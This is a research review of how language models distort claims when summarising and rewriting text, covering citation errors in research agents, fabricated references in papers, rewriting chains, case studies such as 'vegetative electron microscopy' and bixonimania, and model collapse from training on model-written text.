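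The method compares each agent's output only with what that agent received. An agent makes a mistake if it adds unsupported content, relies on uncited material, drops the citations or keeps too few of them. GPT-5 mini judged up to about 200 sentences or extracts per agent from 20 research tasks.

| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from a single document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
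| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

AI-Q's planner made mistakes in 22.0% of its sentences. The clearest difference in errors is between summarising one page at a time, as the searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit do, and combining all the pages found for a query, as AI-Q's searcher does. This suggests that rewriting single documents is less error-prone than combining sources, although the model matters too. TrajectoryKit ran every stage on the small model GPT-OSS-20B, and its single-page summaries contained many more errors than MS-Agent's.

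The researchers also traced faulty sentences in the final reports back through the agents. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors started with the orchestrator and 14.8% with the researcher. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator accounted for 52.6% and the reporter for 47.4%. All of TrajectoryKit's errors started with its orchestrator, which often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

Tracing errors this way tends to attribute them to the last agent, because it works backward from the finished report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. The judge also adds uncertainty, because it chose the same error label as human annotators for only 76% of 50 test sentences.

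Two simple changes based on AI-Q's errors each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 65% to 70% on 50 tasks. The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. One change told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. The other gave it extracts from the cited pages instead of the researchers' notes. The extracts also raised citation precision, the share of citations that are useful, from 88% to 94%.

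### Invented references in published papers

Invented references also appear in scientific papers, which later models may learn from. Models invent references mostly when asked to provide them. Naser found no formal citations in 3,030 model responses to prompts that did not ask for any. A developer could therefore avoid most fabricated citations by not requesting references, but readers would then be unable to trace the resulting corpus to its root sources.

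*LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates how many invented references authors have let through. The researchers searched large publication databases, then Google Scholar, for the titles of 111 million references. Some real works always go unmatched because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so they used the unmatched rate from before language models became common as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

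By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on the social science repository SSRN. The estimate of 146,932 invented references for all of 2025 assumes that trends up to August continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined a 10% sample of papers.

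Language models are probably a major cause, because the excess grew most steeply from mid-2024 and arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates of untraceable references. Most affected papers contained only a few such references among many real ones. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that were later published, 85.3% of the references the researchers classed as invented remained in the published versions.

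Repetition can make an invented reference harder to detect. The audit accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented reference passes if enough authors copy it. The researchers found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues found a much lower rate in the biomedical audit that CIDRAP reported, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million they checked. According to the extracts in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, the audit covered 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, published between January 2023 and February 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references, but the researchers checked only the 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier, a number assigned to each indexed article.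 The fabricated references appeared in 2,810 papers.

Reports of the audit give rates that seem to conflict because some count affected papers and others count fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference, which rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The last figure equals 36 affected papers per 10,000. The letter also gives 56.9 per 10,000 for the same period, which must count fabricated references, since some papers contain several. Its "more than 12 times" increase uses this second measure. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold from 2023 to early 2026.

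Topaz and colleagues' figures imply that by late 2025 about one in 7,700 checked references was fabricated. The excess in PubMed Central a few months earlier was one in 370, about 20 times as high. The identifier requirement probably explains much of the gap. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the audit could detect it only if the reference carried another article's number. Most fabricated references were probably among the 28.5 million that the researchers did not check. The higher estimate could also include some real but obscure works if authors now cite more of them than they did before 2023.

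Three reviewers checked 500 entries and found that Topaz and colleagues' automated system was right in about 91% of the cases it flagged, but nobody measured how many fabrications it missed. The audit also could not determine who or what invented the references. According to Practical Neurology, the possible causes listed in the letter are uncritical use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers). These can overlap, since a paper mill may use a language model.

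### Comparison with human quotation errors

The 16.9% human error rate from Baethge and Jergas measures how often real works fail to support the statements that cite them. It is therefore more comparable to the support rates of deep research agents than to rates of fabricated references, which measure only whether cited works exist. If 79% of an agent's citations are accurate, its error rate is 21%, only slightly above the human estimate. The gap is much wider for GPT-5.4, for which Onweller and colleagues measured a 48% support rate.

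Even this comparison is approximate. People checked the medical quotations, usually against journal articles, and separated major errors from minor ones. The AI audits use model judges, cover many kinds of web page, and often count a small mismatch as a complete failure. A fairer test would use the same judge for human and AI reports on the same questions, so that the judge's errors affected both.

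## Experiments on how claims change when models rewrite them

The audits counted claims that did not match their sources, but most did not record how the claims had changed. Experiments can show this because researchers choose the original text and compare every rewrite with it.

Suppose a study reports: "Among 412 night-shift nurses, those who napped before work made 12% fewer errors, and less fatigue may explain the difference." A model can distort this sentence in at least four ways:

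| Change | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Wider scope | Health workers who nap before work make 12% fewer errors, and less fatigue may explain the difference. |
| Lost hedge | Among 412 night-shift nurses, those who napped before work made 12% fewer errors, and less fatigue explains the difference. |
| Correlation turned into cause | Among 412 night-shift nurses, napping before work prevented 12% of errors, and less fatigue may explain the difference. |
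| Altered number | Among 412 night-shift nurses, those who napped before work made 21% fewer errors, and less fatigue may explain the difference. |

Comparing the figures catches the altered number. The other three changes are harder to notice because they read like ordinary editing, and they often occur together, as all three do in "Napping prevents medical errors by reducing fatigue." Authors in the β amyloid literature dropped a hedge when they turned a hypothesis into a fact.

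### Broader conclusions in summaries of research

The largest experiment on scope is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the originals: 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles.

They classed a text as generalised if any of its conclusions did one of three things:

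- described a whole category without a quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied
- recommended an action.

A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing where each came from, and largely agreed with the original coding (kappa 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The table gives the share of texts with a generalised conclusion for 100 medical abstracts. The accuracy prompt contained an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

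| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, and that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. The second finding is not strong evidence that the Claude models matched the originals, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was twice that of the abstracts, and a test with only 100 summaries could easily miss a real difference.

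Some of the changes are serious. One trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Other changes are slight, such as turning "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats into "does not significantly increase" them. For the four older models under every prompt, the number of summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as newly generalised equals the number that changed from past to present tense, so the overall rates of generalisation seem to depend heavily on tense. New recommendations were much rarer, appearing in 0.5% to 5% of these models' summaries.

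Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, it nearly doubled the odds of one (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The researchers tried only one such instruction, so another wording might work better. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds by 76%.

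Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The odds of such a conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller than this odds ratio. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, about 55% of the models' summaries would. University press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse than these experts.

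Nobody appears to have repeated this test on the leading models of 2026. *Generics in science communication* (2026) includes DeepSeek-V3.1, but it examines how models, scientists and laypeople interpret general claims, not how models summarise studies. Singha Roy and colleagues' audit of later models suggests that overstatement persists, but it used a different measure.

According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. This is consistent with models removing hedges when they rewrite text, but writing habits in the field could have changed for other reasons.

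*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) had models write headlines for abstracts of correlational studies. In one version of the test, 85.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's headlines stayed correlational when the abstract's wording pointed to correlation, compared with 71.7% when it hinted at cause. Human reporters show a similar pattern. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) cites a study of health news in which 81% of stories overstated a causal claim if the university's press release had done so, compared with 18% if it had not.

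### Passing a text from model to model

A summary is usually one step from its source. To study how claims change over many steps, researchers give each model only the previous model's version to rewrite, as in the telephone game.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, through chains of 50 steps. Six models rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it. The researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not whether the facts were preserved.

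They looked for attractors, which are values that texts move towards wherever they start. To find one, they fitted a line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score. Suppose the final score is 2 plus 0.2 times the initial score. A text that starts at 10 ends the first chain at 4, a second chain takes it to 2.8, and further chains bring it close to the attractor, 2.5. The strength of the pull is 1 minus the slope, which is 0.8 here.

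Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, though some were weak. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Attractors were weakest when models rephrased a text and strongest when they continued one, so more constrained tasks preserved more of the original. In tests with Llama3-8B, higher temperature strengthened the attractors when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued the text. Attractors also differed between models. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them.

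Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured how facts changed when small models translated documents of 100 to 200 words from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one original news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. In the version produced after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, the story was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation following an explosion.

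Facts were preserved much better when the text was translated through French, German or Dutch than through Thai. In chains that mixed several languages and models, the score for factual agreement with the original (where 1 means complete agreement) was below 0.08 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. These chains stopped losing facts only when almost none were left. When the models rephrased English text without translating it, facts disappeared more steadily, and the loss had not clearly stopped after 100 rounds.

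When Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated text through French at a temperature near zero, accuracy fell in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1.0, it kept falling. Stricter translation prompts also preserved more facts.

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When a model always chose the most likely next word, it soon fell into a loop. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, models kept producing new sentences for longer. A loop prevents further drift, but it would also preserve any error from the first few steps.

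A newer model lost facts differently. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) put a 195-word news article with 26 marked details through 100 steps of Gemini 3.0 Flash in each of 100 runs. On average, 8.8 details (34%) survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the text was fairly stable after that. The city's name always survived, but half of the hedges were gone after one step.

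The prompt partly explains the loss, because it asked each model to share "the important parts", and the article shrank to about 50 words. The article also contained only two marked hedges, so the result for hedges is based on very little text.

### Small changes over several steps

Suppose each rewrite alters 5% of the claims that are still intact. After five rewrites, 77% of the original claims (0.95⁵) remain intact, and after fourteen, fewer than half do.

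Actual loss rates per step vary widely around 5%. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave models short work briefs containing 12 made-up facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due. Each model had to pass on the whole brief in one of five formats. After six steps, a strong model's messages conveyed at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, an average loss of under 0.5% per step. A model with 1.5 billion parameters retained 61% to 82%, a loss of 3% to 8% per step.

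Zeng's strong model only had to copy information. It had perfect recall after six steps when simply told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers exactly as written. Models that write synthetic corpora are usually allowed to change more, since they turn pages into encyclopedia entries, questions or lesson plans. The briefs also contained no scientific hedges, which models seem to lose more easily than names.

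A constant rate is a simplification as well. The article in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment lost about 5% of its remaining details per step for 20 steps, then almost none. At step 100, 34% of the details remained, whereas a steady 5% loss would have left less than 1%. Fragile details disappear early, leaving those that models tend to keep. Loss can also speed up. In the agent chains of *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), text that had drifted further contained more invented content.

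### Why the errors do not cancel out

If errors were random, a large corpus could correct for them. For example, if 100 reports each shifted a claim's certainty up or down at random by about one point on a ten-point scale, their average would be off by only about 0.1. But if every report also added half a point, the average would be off by about half a point no matter how many reports there were.

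Peters and Chin-Yee's data show a lean toward broader claims. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had only restricted conclusions and 20 had a generalised one. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 and narrowed 3 of the 20. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 and narrowed 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more balanced, broadening 14 of the 80 (18%) and narrowing 3 of the 20 (15%). Its summaries were still broader overall than the abstracts, because most of the abstracts were restricted to begin with.

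Whether a claim becomes more or less confident can depend on how confident it was at the start. Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and sent each through 100 steps. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so the tentative versions became more confident and the most certain ones became less so. In a corpus of research reports, this would distort claims by making speculative and well-established findings sound almost equally certain.

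Research on iterated learning, which studies how information changes as learners pass it on, predicts this kind of convergence. As *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarises the theory, when each learner sees only the previous one's output, the content drifts from the evidence towards what learners already expect.

Using several models helps only if they tend to make different errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Under the formula for correlated reports, three models with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. Neither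 study tested rewriting, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

### Returning to the original

Errors accumulate only when each version is written from the one before it. If a generator writes five versions directly from the source and alters 5% of claims each time, every version keeps 95% of the claims intact, compared with 77% at the end of a five-step chain. Most rephrased web text is one step from its source page, although that page may itself be a rewrite. Writing every version from the source does not remove biases the versions share, because all five can drop the same hedge. No published experiment appears to have compared the two designs on the same texts.

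Models could also repair errors as they rewrite. They softened the overconfident claims in the sweetener texts, but they also hardened the tentative ones, and they had no new evidence about either, so the softening doesn't show that they can correct errors. Zeng tested repair more directly by replacing one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains. The wrong name remained three steps later in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. No model could have corrected it, because the names were invented and the rest of the brief didn't reveal the right one. A model might do better with errors that contradict facts it learned in training.

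A check against the source avoids this problem. If a check caught and repaired four in five alterations, a 5% error rate would fall to 1%, and 95% of claims would survive five steps. Kaliutau measured how well such checks detect changes. He altered one word or phrase in each of 80 passages, for example changing "some streams" to "all streams". A model then reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four model judges compared each version with the original and decided whether it preserved the meaning. The table shows how often the judges wrongly approved the altered versions.

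| Judge | Altered sentence only | Whole passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Judges were much more likely to miss the same change when the surrounding text also differed. The checklist instructed them to examine qualifications, frequency, scope and causal claims, among other things, and to reject any change in certainty. In one case, DeepSeek identified that "often" had become "always" but classed the change as minor and approved the passage.

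These results probably make the checklist look better than it is. In a sample of 24 reworded passages, 20 showed a possible change in meaning beyond the planted one, so a judge could have rejected a passage without noticing the planted change. Kaliutau also did not include fully reworded passages that preserved the meaning. A judge that rejected every fully reworded passage would therefore have scored perfectly, but in a production pipeline it would also discard rewrites that preserved the meaning.

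## Case reports of errors that spread through papers and AI models

The rewriting experiments started from a known text, but an investigator who finds an error in published work has to trace it backwards. Papers, database entries and model outputs can document some of the steps, and the investigator has to infer those that left no record.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to image very small surfaces. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is nonsense, but by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it. According to Retraction Watch, a Russian chemist who comments on papers under a pseudonym noticed the phrase in 2022, in an article about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, then searched for it and found more papers, mostly by authors from Iran.

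Magazinov suggested that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. The words "vegetative cell wall" are in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page would join them. A Google search for the phrase brings up this article, so its digitised text probably contains the mistake.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" could also have come from a translation error. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) explain in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* that the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. They found the phrase in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. Translation could explain its appearance there even without an error in scanning the 1959 article. The publisher MDPI later corrected another article to read "scanning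 electron microscopy", which suggests that its authors had meant the ordinary technique.

Publishers responded inconsistently. Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen article in 2024, citing problems with peer review, references and odd phrases. Elsevier at first defended a 2024 article on bacterial cellulose that used the phrase. A spokesperson said the journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov ridiculed the idea that bacterial cellulose is a vegetative structure, and Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

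Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In GPT-3.5, the phrase was about 2.2 times as likely as the best alternative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced it.

Snoswell and colleagues compared developers' disclosures about their training data and named Common Crawl as the most likely route. This is plausible because GPT-2 and BERT were not trained on Common Crawl, whereas it made up more than 80% of GPT-3's training data, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023). But GPT-3 was also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more rare text, so size could explain part of the difference between the two. A Common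 Crawl page containing the phrase would be stronger evidence, but Snoswell and colleagues do not give one, and they note that few researchers have the computing power to search so much text.

The phrase became more common in papers in the 2020s, which is consistent with models learning it and passing it on to authors. Authors could also have repeated the translation error or copied text from one another. The ibuprofen article matched a Telegram advertisement selling authorship, and paper mills often reuse text.

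| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Software joined two columns of a 1959 article | Inferred, with support from search results |
| Iranian authors or their software mistranslated "scanning" | Inferred from the Persian spelling and MDPI's correction |
| Papers used the phrase before GPT-3 existed | Documented in 2017 and 2019 |
| GPT-3 and later models reproduce the phrase | Documented by tests |
| Common Crawl carried it into training data | Inferred from differences between models |
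| Models passed it to authors of later papers | Inferred; nobody has traced a paper to a model's output |

### Invented researchers

In August 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that academic databases list authors who do not exist. The report, Maiberg's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026), is based on a June preprint, *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026).

Brzozowski and Chung asked nine Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a range of GPT models to invent experts, using 30 prompts for each type of request. When asked for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers, and Gemini used Aris Thorne in 93%. When asked for two, Claude Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen together in 23% of its answers. These names have since become less common in Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used Elena Vasquez in 6% of single-expert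 answers and never produced the pair.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that models favour certain pairs of names as well as individual ones. The 23% figure is weak evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 18 of the 30 answers and Marcus Chen in 9, so the two would appear together in about five answers by chance, and they did so in seven. The evidence is better for the nine Claude models combined, where the names appeared together 26 times and about 13 would be expected by chance.

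The researchers then looked for invented authors on Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, the European physics laboratory. Zenodo gives each upload a DOI, a permanent identifier that other databases can collect. They searched for two nonexistent journals and found 1,655 records. The uploaders had entered publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the registration system's timestamps showed that 99% of the DOIs dated from March and April 2026.

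Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author in these records, although the search had not used her name. She appeared on only 77 of them, just under 5%. The next most frequent name, Liam Chen, was not one that the tested models favoured. The figure of 1,655 therefore counts papers from two fake journals, and most of those papers do not carry a name known to come from a model. Maiberg gives the figure immediately after describing a search for such names, so readers could easily mistake it for a count of papers under those names.

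On ResearchGate, a networking site for academics, the researchers did search by name and found 436 publication records. They also counted pages that combined any two surnames from the invented names, such as Vasquez and Thorne. The number of these pages rose sharply from December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026. Pages combining comparable surnames, such as Ramirez and Fletcher, stayed between 2 and 11 a month, so general growth in uploads does not explain the rise. Some of the people listed could still be real, because the names are not unique.

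The tests document the models' habit and the timestamps show that the dates are false, but the evidence that a model wrote any particular paper is indirect and comes from its listed authors and the pattern of uploads. The fake papers had little reach at first. In May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had not indexed any of the 1,655 records, and Brzozowski and Chung found no sign that real papers were citing them.

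Brzozowski told Maiberg that the invented names are now flowing back into training data. *The Ghost Couple* doesn't test this, but it describes an earlier finding that shows how it could happen. Brzozowski and other colleagues had examined models further trained on text written by Claude Sonnet, using a method that exaggerates the effect of this training on a model's word probabilities. The name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" kept appearing, even though the training texts covered five unrelated subjects, because Claude had used that name for its default expert in all of them.

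### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show students how chatbots pick up information from the web. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024, attributing pink, discoloured eyelids to blue light from screens.

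Both preprints contain obvious warnings. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 26 April, includes the words "this entire paper is made up" in its results. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, describes a trial in 50 "made-up individuals" and credits a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain from *The Simpsons*, for its work in "advanced trickery". A specialist would also have noticed scientific errors. The papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which spans green to red, and the second reports skin types Q to Z on a scale of I to VI.

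Chatbots were already repeating the claim in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said excessive blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

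She attributes the answers mainly to Common Crawl, but also mentions that chatbots now have live web access. Live search is the more likely source of the April 2024 answers, because the first blog post had appeared only in mid-March and the first preprint came out in the last week of April. Developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it, while a search tool can find a new page within days. Later answers could have come from either route, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same models with web search on and off.

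The claim also reached the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. They described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of this condition linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint. How they found the preprint is unknown, so the citation is not evidence that they used an AI tool.

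*Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, 16 months after publication. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), identifies three irrelevant references in the article, including one to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree with the decision. The preprint server withdrew the second preprint 11 days later. Its notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), still lists the invented authors, including a first author whose name translates roughly as "lying loser".

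Osmanovic Thunström believes the *Cureus* citation made the disease more credible to language models. This is possible, because a peer-reviewed article would look like independent support even though it added no evidence. But she describes no measurements from before and after the article appeared, so this remains an inference.

### Why plausible errors are harder to trace

These cases show that false information can pass specific checks. Reviewers and editors accepted a meaningless technique and a fictitious disease, and Zenodo issued DOIs for papers from journals that do not exist. The cases can't show how often this happens, because people investigated them for being strange. Even counting many errors may not reveal how they got into papers, as in the biomedical audit of fabricated references.

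Strange errors are also easier to trace. Suppose two papers contain the same error, and the second may have copied it from the first. A paper that copied the error would certainly contain it, while one that did not would contain it by coincidence with probability p, so finding it in both papers multiplies the odds of copying by 1/p. A nonsense phrase that appears in one unrelated paper in a million raises the odds a millionfold, but a plausible claim that one in five papers on the subject would make anyway raises them only fivefold.

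By the same reasoning, "vegetative electron microscopy" is not a perfect tracer of copying. If translators from Persian often make the same mistake, p is much higher for Iranian papers, and two of them could easily contain the phrase without copying. Critics raised a similar objection to using repeated misprints as evidence that authors copy references.

An odd phrase is also easy to search for. The Problematic Paper Screener checks 130 million articles every week for known warning signs, including "vegetative electron microscopy", but it can't look for an error that nobody has reported. A false claim in ordinary language has no fixed wording to search for, and a reader may see nothing wrong with it. Pamela Leung and colleagues could trace misuse of the five-sentence letter on addiction because later papers cited it. A citation search would have missed any paper that repeated the claim without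 a reference.

The bixonimania preprints made a plausible claim traceable by attaching a new word to it. If they had said instead that blue light from screens worsens ordinary dark circles, chatbots and authors could have repeated that claim just as readily. Banchhor and colleagues reported that patients with more severe discolouration spent more time looking at screens, so an investigator would have had no way to tell whether a later statement came from the invented trial or from real patients.

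## Theory and experiments on repeated training on model-written text

A model that has learned a false claim or an invented name can write it into the text that trains the next model. Most research on this loop concerns model collapse, the loss of quality or variety over generations. It explains the disappearance of rare claims better than the spread of false ones.

### How a rare claim disappears

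Suppose 1% of the documents on a subject state a certain claim, and a model reproduces that rate, so each document it writes has a 1% chance of stating the claim. It writes 200 new documents, and a developer trains the next model on those alone. On average two of the 200 state the claim, but the chance that none does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If none does, the claim is missing from the next model's training data, and no later model can recover it because each one learns only from its predecessor's output.

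A claim that survives the first round can still vanish later, since two copies may become one or four in the next round. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that this process must end with every document the same, and that each version's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. The claim therefore has a 99% chance of vanishing and a 1% chance of ending up in every document, whether or not it is true. Gene variants drift in the same way in small populations, and a standard approximation from genetics puts the average time until one of these outcomes occurs at about 22 rounds.

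If a model is expected to write λ copies of a claim, the chance of losing the claim in one round is about e^(−λ), which is 37% for one expected copy and 0.7% for five. Even a corpus of a trillion tokens can therefore lose a specialised finding if only one or two of its documents are expected to state it.

Real generators usually lose rare claims faster than this, because developers often set them to favour likely words. Suppose stating the claim depends on a single choice to which the model gives a 1% probability. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds, the model makes that choice only about once in 9,800 documents. The expected number of copies in 200 documents falls from two to 0.02, so the claim almost certainly disappears in the first round.

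### Shrinking variance

Shumailov and colleagues also analyse a bell curve. Each model estimates the mean and variance from a sample, then draws a new sample of the same size from the fitted curve for the next model to use. Over enough rounds, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1.

The variance shrinks in a typical run, even though each estimate of it is right on average, because the errors multiply. For example, a variance that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of its starting value. With 100 samples per round, the variance in a typical run falls by about 1% each round, to about 36% of its original value after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. The average across runs stays the same because a few runs have very large variances.

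The mean also drifts, because nothing corrects the sampling error from earlier rounds. After 100 rounds, its average squared distance from the true mean equals the original variance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this drift, not the loss of variance, makes the total error in the theorem grow without limit. A sequence of models can thus lose variety and move away from the truth for separate reasons.

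Both results assume a fixed sample size and no retained data. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) strengthens the mathematics for such simple models and finds that collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or the developer keeps the older data.

### The first language-model experiment

To test repeated training on model-written text, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small language model pretrained by Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token passage from the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens. This produced as much text as the original dataset contained, and they used it to train the next generation of the model.

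The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. In the runs without original text, perplexity rose over the next generations. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the results as then levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

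The samples deteriorated more visibly. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Suppressing repeated phrases did not help and roughly doubled perplexity.

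The design probably made the narrowing worse. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out rarer ones. They also kept the dataset the same size, whereas developers have tended to train each new model on more data.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared adding model-written text to the existing training data with using it to replace that data. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The next model's error on held-out stories rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones.

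The added data also gave later models more to train on, so the researchers ran a version in which the synthetic data replacing the old data grew at the same rate. Error still rose, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original TinyStories, so the experiment shows that keeping the starting data helps, but it does not test whether human writing has a special role.

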